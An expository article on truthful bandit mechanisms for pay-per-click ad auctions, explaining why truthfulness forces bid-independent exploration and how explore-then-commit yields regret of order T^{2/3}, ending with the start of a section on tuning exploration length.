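# Regret of order T^{2/3} in truthful bandit mechanisms and the explore-then-commit tradeoff

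## What is a truthful bandit mechanism, and what does its regret measure?

A bandit mechanism is an auction that sells the same thing repeatedly to the same bidders while the seller learns how much each sale is likely to produce. The standard example is an advertising slot on a web page. Advertisers pay only when a visitor clicks, so the seller wants to show the ad with the best combination of price per click and chance of a click, but can learn the chance of a click only by showing the ad. The mechanism is truthful if no advertiser can gain by misstating what a click is worth to her. Its regret is the total value lost over all rounds because the seller did not know from the start which ad was best.

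When nobody has a reason to lie, good learning algorithms keep regret to about √T over T rounds. Two independent papers, *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) and *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (Devanur and Kakade, 2009), show that when advertisers do have a reason to lie, requiring the mechanism to be truthful raises regret to at least order T^{2/3}, under some technical conditions.

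### The auction when click rates are known

The first search-advertising auctions were not truthful. In 1997 Overture, an early search-advertising company, started selling places on its results pages by the click and charged each advertiser her own bid. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how advertisers then kept outbidding one another. An advertiser who wanted the top place needed to bid only a cent more than her rival, who then had reason to go a cent higher, so the advertiser with the faster bidding robot had the advantage. Google launched a pay-per-click system in February 2002 and tied each advertiser's price to the bid of the advertiser below her.

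With a single slot and known click rates, this idea gives a truthful auction. The advertisers, called agents, are numbered from 1 to k. A click is worth v_i to agent i, which only she knows, and she submits a bid b_i, which may differ from v_i. Her click-through rate (CTR), μ_i, is the probability that a visitor clicks on her ad when it appears, so showing her ad once has an expected value of v_i μ_i. The auction ranks agents by b_i μ_i, shows the top-ranked agent's ad and, if the visitor clicks, charges her the lowest bid with which she would still have won. If agent 1 wins and agent 2 comes second, that price is b_2 μ_2 / μ_1.

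Suppose agent 1 values a click at $2.00 and has a CTR of 5%, while agent 2 values a click at $3.00 and has a CTR of 3%. If both bid honestly, their scores are 10 cents and 9 cents per showing, so agent 1 wins despite the lower bid and pays $1.80 per click. She cannot do better by lying, because any bid above $1.80 wins at the same price, and any bid below it loses her a click worth $2.00 to her that would have cost $1.80. Agent 2 could win by bidding above $3.33, but would then pay $3.33 for a click worth $3.00 to her.

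This argument does not require the CTRs to be accurate. In *Truthful Auctions for Pricing Search Keywords*, Aggarwal, Goel and Motwani (2006) rank ads by weight times bid and prove that, for any fixed weights that do not depend on the bids, suitable prices make honesty optimal. With one slot, their prices reduce to the rule above. If the seller underestimates agent 1's CTR as 4%, agent 1's score falls to 8 cents and agent 2 wins. Each such round wastes a cent of expected value, but neither agent has a reason to lie as long as the bids have not influenced the estimates.

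Google uses the same pricing idea. According to its help page *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, it combines the bid with expected click-through rate and several other factors into a score, and an advertiser pays the minimum needed to beat the competitor immediately below. But when a page has several slots, an advertiser can gain by bidding less than her true value. Aggarwal and colleagues give an example with two slots, where an ad gets clicks at a rate of 0.5 in the upper slot and 0.4 in the lower. Three advertisers value a click at 200, 180 and 100. If all bid truthfully, the first gets the upper slot, pays 180 per click, and makes (200 − 180) × 0.5 = 10 per showing. If she bids 110 instead, she gets the lower slot, pays 100 per click, and makes (200 − 100) × 0.4 = 40. The bandit problem below has only one slot, so the only difficulty comes from learning.

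### Learning the click rates

Now suppose the seller doesn't know the CTRs at first but, to set strategy aside for now, does know what every click is worth. This is an ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different, unknown payoffs. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses ad selection as one of its first examples. In each of T rounds, the algorithm shows one of k ads (the "arms") and observes whether that ad was clicked, but not whether the other ads would have been.

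That last restriction creates the tension between exploration and exploitation. An algorithm that always shows the ad with the best record so far may abandon the best ad after an unlucky start, and will then never collect the data that would correct the mistake. But each round spent on a doubtful ad probably loses some value. The simplest compromise is to test every ad equally for a preset number of rounds and then show only the one that did best, which gives regret of order T^{2/3} up to logarithmic factors. This wastes rounds on ads that already look hopeless.

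Upper-confidence-bound algorithms adapt the amount of testing to the results. The best-known version, UCB1, gives each ad an index,

average reward so far + √(2 log T / n),

where n is the number of times the ad has appeared, and always shows the ad with the highest index. The second term is a margin of error. With T at a million it is about 0.53 after 100 showings and 0.05 after 10,000. So an ad can come out on top either because it has done well or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and Slivkins observes that both are good reasons for showing it. An ad with a poor record gradually loses its claim to further trials, though never on the strength of a handful of bad rounds.

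Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some ad falls short of the best one by Δ per showing. With near certainty, every ad's average is within its margin of error of the true mean. The best ad's index is then at least its true mean, and the inferior ad's index is at most its true mean plus twice its margin. UCB1 can therefore prefer the inferior ad after n showings only if Δ ≤ 2√(2 log T / n), which limits that ad to about 8 log T / Δ² showings. Each showing loses Δ, so the total loss is at most about 8 log T / Δ. The loss also can't exceed ΔT, even if the ad appears in every round, and this bound is the tighter one when Δ is very small. The two bounds are equal when Δ is near √(8 log T / T), where each is about √(8T log T). An inferior ad does the most damage near this gap, because a smaller gap loses less per showing and UCB1 detects a larger one sooner.

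Regret rates are usually written in order-of-growth notation. For large T, O(f(T)) means at most some constant times f(T), Ω(f(T)) means at least some constant times f(T), and Θ(f(T)) means both. With k ads, the worst-case regret of UCB1 is O(√(kT log T)). When the gaps are large and fixed, the same calculation gives a much smaller regret that grows only with log T.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Slivkins proves a lower bound of Ω(√(kT)) using k arms, one of which gives a reward with probability (1 + ε)/2 and the rest with probability 1/2. Telling the good arm from the others takes on the order of 1/ε² trials of each. If ε is about √(k/T), the T rounds run out before the algorithm has enough evidence, and it loses a constant fraction of ε in each round. The remaining logarithm comes from UCB1 rather than from the problem itself. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based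 Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) contrasts UCB1 with a variant called MOSS, whose margin of error falls to zero once an arm has had its even share of T/k trials. MOSS achieves O(√(kT)), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

### Adding private values

The seller does not know what a click is worth to each advertiser, so a bandit mechanism asks for this information before it starts learning. In the model of Babaioff and colleagues, each of k ≥ 2 advertisers submits a single bid per click before the first round. The mechanism then runs for T rounds, showing one ad in each and observing whether it gets a click. It may wait until after round T to collect all payments.

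The mechanism has two parts. The allocation rule is in effect a bandit algorithm that takes bids as an extra input, and it selects which ad to show using the bids and the clicks observed in earlier rounds. The payment rule sets what each agent owes and can use only the bids and the observed clicks.

To say what the mechanism has not seen, the theory uses a click realization: the full table recording, for every agent and every round, whether a click would occur if her ad appeared in that round. With two agents and a million rounds the table has two million entries, and the mechanism sees half of them. Write ρ for the table, b_{−i} for the bids of everyone except agent i, C_i for the number of clicks agent i receives, and P_i for her total payment. Her utility is the value of her clicks minus what she pays, v_i C_i − P_i. The mechanism is truthful if, for every agent i, every value v_i, every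 alternative bid b_i, every b_{−i} and every ρ,

v_i C_i(v_i, b_{−i}; ρ) − P_i(v_i, b_{−i}; ρ) ≥ v_i C_i(b_i, b_{−i}; ρ) − P_i(b_i, b_{−i}; ρ).

The left side is what she gets by bidding her true value, and the right side is what she gets by bidding anything else. Both papers also rule out bribes and entry fees. Babaioff and colleagues do so by requiring that an agent's payment shrink to zero as her bid does. For a truthful mechanism, this is equivalent to requiring that the price per click always lie between zero and the bid.

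This standard is demanding because honest bidding must be best for every ρ, even an unlikely table in which an ad with a low CTR would get a click in every round. A designer might reasonably accept a weaker definition that requires honesty to be best only on average over the clicks. Under the stronger definition, an agent can see that she should bid honestly without having any beliefs about CTRs or being risk-neutral. The guarantee also holds if CTRs change over time, and even after seeing the clicks, she will never find that she would have done better by lying.

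Other features of the model make the designer's task easier. Because payment is delayed until the end, the payment rule can use every click the mechanism has observed. Devanur and Kakade first study auctions that take a new bid in every round and charge immediately, then prove the same lower bound for the version with one bid and payment at the end. The second result is stronger because it shows that the extra freedom does not help.

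A bandit algorithm can take bids into account by multiplying each ad's UCB1 index by the agent's bid and showing the ad with the highest product. How much the agents should pay is much less obvious. In the one-shot auction, the winner paid the lowest bid that would still have won. Over many rounds, a lower bid would have led the algorithm to show different ads and learn different things, so the price can depend on clicks that were never observed.

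### What regret counts

The goal in this model is social welfare, the total gain to everybody concerned, with the seller included. Agent i gains v_i C_i − P_i and the seller gains the sum of the payments. Added together, the payments cancel, leaving Σ v_i C_i, the value of all the clicks. A payment moves money from an advertiser to the seller without creating or destroying any. Regret compares the expected welfare of the mechanism with that of an imaginary seller who knows all the values and CTRs and shows the best ad throughout:

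R(T) = T · max_i v_i μ_i − E[Σ_t v_{i(t)} μ_{i(t)}],

where i(t) is the agent whose ad appears in round t and the bids are honest. In the earlier example the best ad yields 10 cents a round in expectation and the other 9. A mechanism that shows the second ad in 5,000 rounds out of 100,000 has a regret of $50, whatever it charges.

Given the bids, regret thus depends only on the allocation rule. The payment rule matters because it determines whether agents have reason to bid honestly. If every agent bids her true value, choosing which ad to show is a standard bandit problem with a reward of v_i for each click on ad i, and the mechanism's regret is that of a bandit algorithm. Any gap in regret between the best algorithm and the best truthful mechanism is therefore due to the truthfulness requirement.

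A seller may care more about revenue than welfare. Babaioff and colleagues defend welfare as the objective, arguing that search platforms compete for advertisers, who prefer a platform that leaves them better off. Devanur and Kakade instead measure the revenue lost relative to a second-price auction run with known CTRs.

A mechanism is usually judged by its worst-case regret, the largest value of R(T) over all CTRs and all private values up to some maximum. Regret on a single problem is a poor measure, because a mechanism that happened to favour the right ad from the start would have none. The two rates compare as follows when the maximum private value is 1 and constants are left out.

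| Rounds T | √T | T^{2/3} | Ratio, T^{1/6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 31,623 | 1,000,000 | 31.6 |

Devanur and Kakade call the factor in the last column the "price of truthfulness". It grows slowly with T, and at realistic values of T the omitted constants and logarithms could noticeably raise or lower it. It also depends on the number of agents, k. Babaioff and colleagues' lower bound grows as k^{1/3} T^{2/3}, while the regret of the best bandit algorithms grows as √(kT). With ten agents and a million rounds, these are about 21,500 and 3,200, so the ratio is nearly 7 instead of 10.

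Both rates grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero either way, but it does so more slowly at the T^{2/3} rate. Leaving out constants, the average loss falls to 1% of the maximum value after 10,000 rounds at the √T rate and after a million at the T^{2/3} rate. Reaching 0.1% takes a million rounds at the √T rate and a billion at the T^{2/3} rate.

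## Why can a truthful mechanism not learn from rounds that depend on bids?

For each allocation rule, at most one payment rule makes a bandit mechanism truthful. If the mechanism learns from rounds allocated based on bids, it may lack the click data needed to compute those payments.

### The only payments that work

Fix the click realization and everyone else's bids, so that an agent's clicks C(x) and payment P(x) depend only on her own bid x. Now compare two possible values, x < y. An agent whose value is y must not gain by bidding x, and an agent whose value is x must not gain by bidding y:

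y C(y) − P(y) ≥ y C(x) − P(x),

x C(x) − P(x) ≥ x C(y) − P(y).

Rearranging these gives

x [C(y) − C(x)] ≤ P(y) − P(x) ≤ y [C(y) − C(x)].

Since x is smaller than y, this is possible only if C(y) ≥ C(x), so an agent's clicks must never fall when her bid rises. The inequalities also pin down the payments. Clicks come in whole numbers, so as the bid rises, C stays flat for a while and then jumps. If x is just below a jump and y just above it, the inequalities squeeze the price of each extra click to the bid at which the jump occurs. Adding up the jumps between zero and b_i gives

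P_i(b_i) = b_i C_i(b_i) − ∫₀^{b_i} C_i(x) dx.

The first term is what agent i would owe if she paid her own bid for every click, and the integral is a discount. In the earlier example with known CTRs, agent 1 bids $2.00 and would win with any bid above $1.80, so her discount is 20 cents a click and she pays $1.80, as before.

Myerson (1981) proved this result for single-item auctions, and Archer and Tardos (2001) extended it to a wider class of problems in which a single number describes each agent's private information. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) give a general version in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*. Suitable payments exist only if the allocation never falls as the bid rises, and they are unique except for an extra amount that does not depend on the agent's own bid. That amount is zero because bribes and entry fees are banned.

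These payments are also sufficient for truthfulness when C is non-decreasing. An agent with value v who bids b loses ∫_b^v [C(x) − C(b)] dx compared with bidding honestly, and this loss is never negative, whether b is above or below v.

The integral is hard to evaluate because it runs over every bid from zero to b_i, and the mechanism has to know how many clicks the agent would have received at each lower bid. With known CTRs and a single round this is easy, because a lower bid either wins the same slot or loses it. In a bandit mechanism, a lower bid would have sent some rounds to other ads, and the clicks on those ads could have changed the algorithm's later choices.

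### A click that nobody saw

Two agents and two rounds are enough to show the problem. Agent 2 bids 1. In round 1 the mechanism shows ad 1 if agent 1 bids above 1, and otherwise shows ad 2. If ad 2 appeared in round 1 and got no click, the mechanism shows ad 1 in round 2 if agent 1 bids above 1/2. In all other cases the threshold is still 1. This is a reasonable way to learn, since the lack of a click is evidence against ad 2.

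Agent 1 bids 2, so her ad appears in both rounds, and visitors click on it both times. Her clicks at other bids would have been as follows.

| Agent 1's bid | Her clicks if ad 2 would have got a click in round 1 | Her clicks if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 1/2, up to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 1 | 2 | 2 |

If ad 2 would have got a click, the integral from 0 to 2 is 2 and agent 1 must pay 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. If not, the integral is 2.5 and she must pay 1.5. But ad 2 did not appear in round 1, so nobody knows which payment is correct.

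The mechanism cannot solve this by charging an amount in between. Suppose it charges 1.75 for two clicks. If ad 2 would have got a click, an agent 1 with a value of 0.9 gains nothing by bidding honestly, but by bidding 2 she gets two clicks worth 1.8 for 1.75. If ad 2 would have got no click, an agent 1 with a value of 1.1 gains 2.2 − 1.75 = 0.45 by bidding honestly, but by bidding 0.8 she gets one click for 0.5 and gains 0.6. The charge would have to be at least 2 to remove the incentive to overbid and at most 1.5 to remove the incentive to underbid.

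There are two ways to repair the mechanism. It could ignore the bids in round 1 and show ad 2 there, so that it always sees the click it needs. It could then charge agent 1 either 1 or 1/2 for winning round 2. Alternatively, it could keep awarding round 1 to the higher bidder but not learn from what happens in that round. It would then require a bid above 1 in both rounds and charge 2 for both clicks.

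### Raising a bid must never lose a round

Babaioff and colleagues prove that every truthful mechanism with two agents has to make this choice in every round, under the conditions explained below. Their proof starts with a stronger form of the rule that clicks must not fall as a bid rises. An allocation rule is pointwise monotone if, for every click realization, an agent who raises her bid keeps every round in which her ad already appeared. Gaining a different round does not make up for losing one of these.

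Ordinary bandit algorithms do not have this property. Take UCB1 with each index multiplied by the agent's bid, and let T = 4. Ad 1 appears in round 1 and ad 2 in round 2, and both get clicks. Suppose neither ad would get a click in round 3, but ad 1 would get one in round 4. If the bids are nearly equal, the agent with the slightly higher bid wins round 3, her index drops when her ad gets no click, and her rival wins round 4. Agent 1 therefore gets two clicks if she bids just below agent 2, but only one if she bids just above. Because her clicks fall as her bid rises, no payments could make this rule truthful, even payments computed from the whole table.

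To see why a truthful mechanism must be pointwise monotone, suppose that ad i appears in round t when agent i bids b, but not when she bids some higher amount b⁺. Let ρ be a table in which ad i would not get a click in round t and no ad gets a click after round t. Let ρ′ be the same table, except that ad i would get a click in round t. If agent i bids b⁺, her ad does not appear in round t, so the mechanism receives the same clicks under both tables and must charge her the same amount.

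But the payment formula gives different amounts for the two tables. When she bids near b, her ad appears in round t and gets one more click under ρ′ than under ρ. No other bid offsets this difference, because the two tables agree before round t and contain no clicks after it. The integral is therefore larger under ρ′ and the correct payment is smaller, which contradicts the previous step. The proof uses very unlikely tables, in which clicks stop after some round, but a mechanism that is truthful for every click realization must be truthful for these too.

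### Why exploration has to ignore the bids

A round is influential for a given click realization if, for some bids, reversing its click outcome would change which ad appears in some later round. These are the rounds from which the mechanism learns something it later uses. An allocation rule is exploration-separated if, for every click realization, the ad it shows in each influential round does not depend on the bids.

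Babaioff and colleagues prove that, with two agents, a deterministic, scale-free and non-degenerate allocation rule can be paired with a payment rule that makes it truthful and normalized if and only if the allocation rule is pointwise monotone and exploration-separated.

The main part of the proof shows that a truthful mechanism must be exploration-separated. Suppose it is not, so that for some table ρ there is an influential round t in which the choice of ad depends on the bids. Pick bids b₁ and b₂ for which the outcome of round t matters later, and suppose that ad 2 appears in round t with those bids. Let ρ′ be the same table with ad 2's entry for round t reversed, and let t′ be the first round in which ρ and ρ′ lead to different ads. Among such counterexamples, choose one with the earliest t′. Entries for round t′ and later cannot affect which ads appear through round t′, so the proof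 can assume that ad 1 would get a click in round t′ and that there are no clicks afterwards.

Agent 1 could have won round t by bidding more. Since the choice of ad in round t depends on the bids, some pair of bids gives her the round. Multiplying both bids by the same number doesn't change which ad is chosen, so we can rescale the pair until agent 2's bid is b₂. Agent 1 then wins round t with some bid b₁⁺. This bid must be higher than b₁, because if it were lower, raising it to b₁ would lose her the round and violate pointwise monotonicity.

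When agent 1 bids b₁⁺, the mechanism does not observe whether ad 2 would have got a click in round t. It observes the same clicks under ρ and ρ′, so it must charge her the same amount in both cases. The next step is to check whether the payment formula gives equal payments.

For any bid up to b₁⁺, the two tables lead to the same ads before round t′, because an earlier difference would contradict the choice of t′. There are no clicks after t′, so agent 1's clicks can differ only in round t′. At the bid b₁ they do differ, because her ad appears in that round under only one of the tables. We can assume it appears under ρ′.

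No other bid x can offset this difference in the integral. To do so, her ad would have to appear in round t′ under ρ but not under ρ′ when she bids x. If x is below b₁, then raising the bid from x to b₁ loses her round t′ under ρ. If x is above b₁, then raising the bid from b₁ to x loses her round t′ under ρ′. Both cases contradict pointwise monotonicity. The difference also holds over an interval of bids around b₁, so the integral is strictly larger under ρ′. Agent 1 should therefore pay less under ρ′ than under ρ, but the mechanism can't distinguish between them.

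In the two-round example, t is round 1 and t′ is round 2. The bid b₁ can be anything between 1/2 and 1, b₁⁺ is 2, and the integrals differ by 1/2.

The converse holds because the mechanism can compute the payments from the clicks it has seen. To compute agent i's payment, it must work out how many clicks she would have received at each lower bid, which it can do by rerunning the allocation rule with that bid. Pointwise monotonicity guarantees that at a lower bid her ad appears only in rounds where it really did appear, so the mechanism has seen all of her own clicks that matter. The simulation may also require clicks on a rival's ad in rounds that agent i actually won. Exploration separation guarantees that those clicks have no effect on later rounds, since the choice of ad in those rounds depends on the bids. The mechanism can therefore assign the unseen clicks any values and still get the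 right payment.

Under the same formula, agents pay nothing for clicks in influential rounds. An agent receives those clicks whatever it bids, so they add the same amount to b_i C_i(b_i) as to the integral.

Devanur and Kakade derive the obstacle slightly differently. They call a round competitive for bidder 1 if, whatever bidder 2 bids, bidder 1 can win it with a high enough bid. They prove that bidder 2's click in a competitive round cannot affect whether bidder 1 wins any later round. In their simpler model the mechanism charges immediately, so the price of a later round is the lowest bid that would have won it. In the example, that price for round 2 is 1 or 1/2, depending on the missing click from round 1.

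Under exploration separation, a mechanism may use clicks from earlier influential rounds to decide which ad to test next, so exploration need not all come first or follow a fixed schedule. It still can't concentrate its tests on the ads that look most valuable, because value depends on the bid as well as the CTR. An ad with half the CTR of its rival is the better choice if its owner values a click three times as much. UCB1 saves rounds by testing weak candidates less often, but a mechanism that must ignore bids while testing can't identify the weak ones, which is why its regret is higher.

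Babaioff and colleagues show in a 2010 paper that the main obstacle is missing information, although pointwise monotonicity is also a demanding condition. They construct a deterministic allocation rule under which an agent's clicks never fall as her bid rises, for any click realization, and its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. If the mechanism could see the full table of clicks, the payment formula would make this rule truthful. The mechanism cannot compute these payments from the observed clicks alone, but it can get around the problem by occasionally replacing bids with lower ones at random before it runs the rule.

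### What the technical conditions do

A deterministic rule picks one ad for each set of bids and observed clicks. In the proof, any change in round t′ is therefore a complete switch from one ad to the other, and pointwise monotonicity forces all the switches to go in the same direction. If the rule were randomized, a click in round t could raise agent 1's chance of being chosen at some bids and lower it at others, and these effects could cancel in the integral.

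A scale-free rule gives the same result when all bids are multiplied by the same number, for example when everybody switches from dollars to cents. Without this condition, the two-agent theorem is false. Suppose ad 1 appears in both rounds if agent 2 bids less than $10. If she bids $10 or more, ad 2 appears in round 1, and ad 1 wins round 2 only if b₁ exceeds b₂ after a click or b₂/2 after no click. Round 1 is influential, and the choice of ad in that round depends on agent 2's bid. But agent 1 cannot change that choice, so whenever round 1 matters for her payment, the mechanism has observed whether ad 2 was clicked. Agent 2's payment is not a problem either, because her ad never appears at bids below $10, and the mechanism observes her round-1 outcome at bids of $10 or more.

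Non-degeneracy is needed because changing a function at a single point does not change its integral. Roughly, the condition requires that whatever the rule does at one bid, it also does throughout some interval containing that bid. Babaioff and colleagues give a two-round counterexample that violates the condition. The higher bidder wins both rounds, except that in an exact tie agent 1 gets round 1 and keeps round 2 only if her ad gets a click. The mechanism learns from a round that depends on bids, but only when b₁ = b₂, and this does not affect any payment. Without the condition, the structural results still hold for almost all combinations of bids, and the lower bounds on regret are unchanged.

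Normalization bans bribes and entry fees. Without it, the payment formula allows an extra charge that may vary with the clicks but not with the agent's own bid. In principle, such a charge could be higher in one table than in another by just enough to cancel the difference between the two correct payments. In the example, agent 1 would have to pay a fee 0.5 higher when ad 2 gets no click in round 1, but only if her own ad would get a click in round 2. When she bids below 1/2, her ad never appears, so the mechanism can't determine whether to charge the higher fee. Requiring normalized payments rules out such schemes, so the general proof doesn't have to deal with them.

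### More than two agents

With three or more agents, a truthful mechanism has slightly more freedom. Computing agent i's payment means varying her bid while the other bids stay fixed, so another agent's bid can decide who appears in an influential round, as long as agent i's own bid cannot change that choice.

Babaioff and colleagues' weaker condition is weak separation, which requires every round to be secured from each agent it influences. For given bids and a given click realization, a round is secured from an agent if she cannot change which ad appears in it by raising her bid. A round influences an agent if its click outcome changes whether her ad appears in some later round. The general theorem is that a deterministic, non-degenerate allocation rule has payments that make it truthful and normalized if and only if it is pointwise monotone and weakly separated. The theorem holds for any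 number of agents and does not assume that the rule is scale-free.

The following three-agent rule uses the extra freedom. If agent 1 bids more than agent 2, ad 1 appears in both rounds. Otherwise ad 3 appears in round 1, and ads 2 and 3 compete for round 2 on the basis of their bids, with agent 3's bid halved if ad 3 got no click. Round 1 is influential, and the choice between ads 1 and 3 depends on the bids, so the rule is not exploration-separated. But whether ad 3 gets a click affects only agents 2 and 3, and neither of them can take round 1 away from ad 3 by bidding more. Agent 1 could, but a click on ad 3 makes no difference to her. If she wins, she pays agent 2's bid for each click, which the mechanism can calculate without knowing any unseen clicks.

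Under this rule, when agent 2 raises her bid past agent 1's, round 1 passes from ad 1 to ad 3 rather than to ad 2. A condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adapted from the theory of voting and social choice, rules this out. An allocation rule satisfies IIA if, for any click realization and any round, a change in one agent's bid cannot transfer the round from a second agent to a third. With only two agents, the condition holds automatically.

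Babaioff and colleagues prove that adding IIA makes weak separation and exploration separation equivalent for deterministic rules that are non-degenerate, scale-free and pointwise monotone. The difficult direction is showing that weak separation implies exploration separation. The proof supposes that a rule is weakly separated but not exploration-separated, then follows an influential round and the later round it affects while changing one agent's bid at a time. IIA limits which agents can receive each round when a bid changes. As a result, the click in the influential round can affect the later round only if two agents' bids have one particular ratio, which non-degeneracy rules out.

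IIA is usually easy to satisfy within a single round. If the mechanism ranks ads by bid times estimated CTR and the estimates are fixed, a higher bid from agent i can only win the round for her or leave the winner unchanged. Over several rounds the condition is harder to satisfy, because agent i's higher bid may win an early round that would have gone to agent j. The mechanism then has less evidence about ad j, so a later round may go to agent l instead of j. In the 2013 version of their paper, Babaioff and colleagues left open how restrictive IIA is and whether the lower bound on regret for more than two agents holds without it.

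When a page has several slots, an ad may do well in one position and badly in another. Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari (2010) adapt both conditions to this case in *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions*. Their weaker version of pointwise monotonicity requires that an ad shown in some slot still appear in that slot or a higher one if its owner raises her bid. If the mechanism has no information about how an ad's CTRs in different slots are related, truthfulness requires a stricter version, and they find that regret then grows in proportion to T.

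### The Gonen–Pavlov mechanism

An early attempt at a truthful bandit mechanism had the missing-click problem before anyone had described it. *An Incentive-Compatible Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism* (Gonen and Pavlov, 2007) proposed an auction that collects bids at the start and then tests the ads in stages. In the single-slot version, every remaining ad appears once per stage. The mechanism multiplies each ad's observed click rate by its owner's bid and drops any ad whose result is too far below the best to be explained by sampling error. Once only one ad is left, it gets all the remaining rounds. As in a second-price auction, the price per click depends on the runner-up. It equals the runner-up's bid times the runner-up's estimated click rate, divided by the estimated click rate of the ad that was clicked.

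This is a sensible learning algorithm, and the price looks like the one that works when CTRs are known. Gonen and Pavlov claimed that the auction was truthful both with high probability and in expectation. Devanur and Kakade reply that it is not truthful even with a single slot. Only one pricing rule could make its allocation truthful, and that rule depends on clicks the auction does not observe. In the June 2009 version of their paper, Babaioff and colleagues also say that the mechanism lacks the claimed properties and that Gonen and Pavlov confirmed this to them.

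The problem comes from how the mechanism drops ads. Suppose agent 1 bids so high that the mechanism drops ad 2 after 100 showings. If agent 1 had bid somewhat less, ad 2 would have stayed in for further stages, where it might have done badly and been dropped anyway, or done well and eliminated ad 1. Agent 1's correct payment depends on which would have happened at each lower bid, and so on how visitors would have responded to showings of ad 2 that never took place. The second-price formula doesn't account for those responses because it uses only the estimates the mechanism has.

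Gonen and Pavlov overlook this in their argument for truthfulness because they treat the rounds separately. They reason that if an agent cannot gain by lying in any one round, she cannot gain over the whole auction, and that an agent who stays in the auction cannot affect the CTR the algorithm finds for her. This would be correct if the estimates were fixed, as it is for any auction that ranks ads by bids times fixed weights. But in their mechanism the bids determine how long each ad is tested, and therefore the estimates used to set later prices. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to test every ad for a number of rounds chosen in advance and use the bids only afterwards.

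## How does round-robin exploration followed by commitment produce T^{2/3}?

The mechanism that Babaioff and colleagues call naive first tests every ad equally often without using the bids, then uses the bids once to pick an ad for all the remaining rounds.

1. Collect a bid b_i from each of the k agents.
2. For M rounds, show the ads in rotation, so that each appears M/k times. Charge nothing. Let c_i be the number of clicks on ad i.
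3. Find the agent with the largest c_i b_i, breaking ties in a preset order, and show her ad in every remaining round.
4. For each click in those remaining rounds, charge her the second-largest c_j b_j divided by her own c_i.

The seller fixes M in advance, using only T and k. Suppose M is 10,000 and there are two agents, who bid $2.00 and $3.00. If their ads get 250 and 150 clicks in 5,000 showings each, the scores are 500 and 450. Agent 1 wins and pays 450/250 = $1.80 per click, as she did in the auction with known CTRs of 5% and 3%. If her ad had happened to get only 200 clicks, agent 2 would have won with a score of 450 to 400 and paid 400/150, or about $2.67 per click.

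### Why honest bidding is optimal

The rotation ignores the bids, so for a fixed click realization, the counts c_i and agent i's clicks during exploration are the same whatever anybody bids. Those clicks are also free, so her bid matters only for the remaining rounds.

In those rounds she faces a price per click of p_i = max_{j≠i} c_j b_j / c_i, which does not depend on her own bid. Her bid decides only whether she wins every remaining round at that price or none of them. As in the auction with known CTRs, an honest bid wins exactly when v_i exceeds p_i, which is when winning is worthwhile. The number of clicks she gets after winning affects the size of her gain or loss but cannot turn one into the other, so honesty is optimal for every click realization, as the definition of truthfulness requires.

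The price also agrees with the general payment formula. Suppose a winner gets c_i clicks during exploration and N afterwards. She would get only c_i clicks if she bid below p_i, and c_i + N if she bid above it, so the formula gives b_i(c_i + N) − [b_i c_i + (b_i − p_i)N] = p_i N.

The proof depends on freezing the counts after round M. The mechanism keeps showing the winning ad even if that ad later does much worse than it did in the test. If later clicks could change the allocation, the mechanism would be using clicks from rounds that the bids had allocated, and the missing-click problem would return.

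Devanur and Kakade use almost the same mechanism but let agents submit a new bid in every round. Their weights are the estimated CTRs plus a margin of error, rather than raw click counts. These weights do not depend on the bids either, so each round after exploration is a separate second-price auction, and an agent's bid in one round cannot affect any other round. This version remains truthful when the value of a click changes over time.

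### Balancing the two costs

Let the largest possible value of a click be 1. The M exploration rounds add at most M to the regret, because no round can lose more than 1. The regret from commitment depends on how accurate the estimates are. Each of the k ads appears M/k times during exploration, so its estimated CTR has a standard deviation of at most ½√(k/M).

Let r be the largest error among the k estimates, let j be the best agent and let w be the agent who wins. Writing μ̂ for an estimated CTR,

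(μ_w + r) v_w ≥ μ̂_w v_w ≥ μ̂_j v_j ≥ (μ_j − r) v_j.

The middle inequality holds because w won, and the other two because no estimate is off by more than r. Rearranging gives μ_j v_j − μ_w v_w ≤ r(v_j + v_w) ≤ 2r. The mechanism thus loses at most 2r in each round after commitment. Since r is of order √(k/M), total regret is at most of order

M + T√(k/M).

More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. With two agents and a million rounds, the terms compare as follows.

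| M | Exploration, M | Commitment, T√(k/M) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44,700 | 45,700 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,100 | 24,100 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,500 | 104,500 |

The terms are equal when M^{3/2} = T√k, which gives M = k^{1/3}T^{2/3} and regret of the same order. In this example, M is about 12,600 rounds. The exact minimizer is somewhat smaller, but using it changes only the constant. Up to logarithms, no deterministic exploration-separated rule can achieve a better rate, as the next section explains.

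The logarithms enter because Babaioff and colleagues want every estimate to be accurate with near certainty. They allow a margin of error of √(8 log T / (M/k)), which any one estimate exceeds with probability at most T^{−4}. To allow for this wider margin, they explore for M = k^{1/3}T^{2/3}(log T)^{1/3} rounds, and the regret from exploration and the regret from commitment are then both of that order. They state the regret in their lemma with a factor of (log T)^{2/3}, but their choice of M gives the smaller factor (log T)^{1/3}. At a million rounds, these factors are about 5.8 and 2.4, respectively.

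Even the smaller factor can be avoided. Regret is an average over clicks, and for k ≥ 2 the largest of k errors averages at most order √(k log k / M). Balancing with this bound gives regret of order (k log k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}, which has no logarithm of T when the number of agents is fixed.

### Two auctions that need different amounts of testing

Exploration adds the most regret when one ad is much more valuable than the other, whereas committing to the wrong ad is likely only when their values are close. A mechanism that has to fix M in advance must limit regret in both cases.

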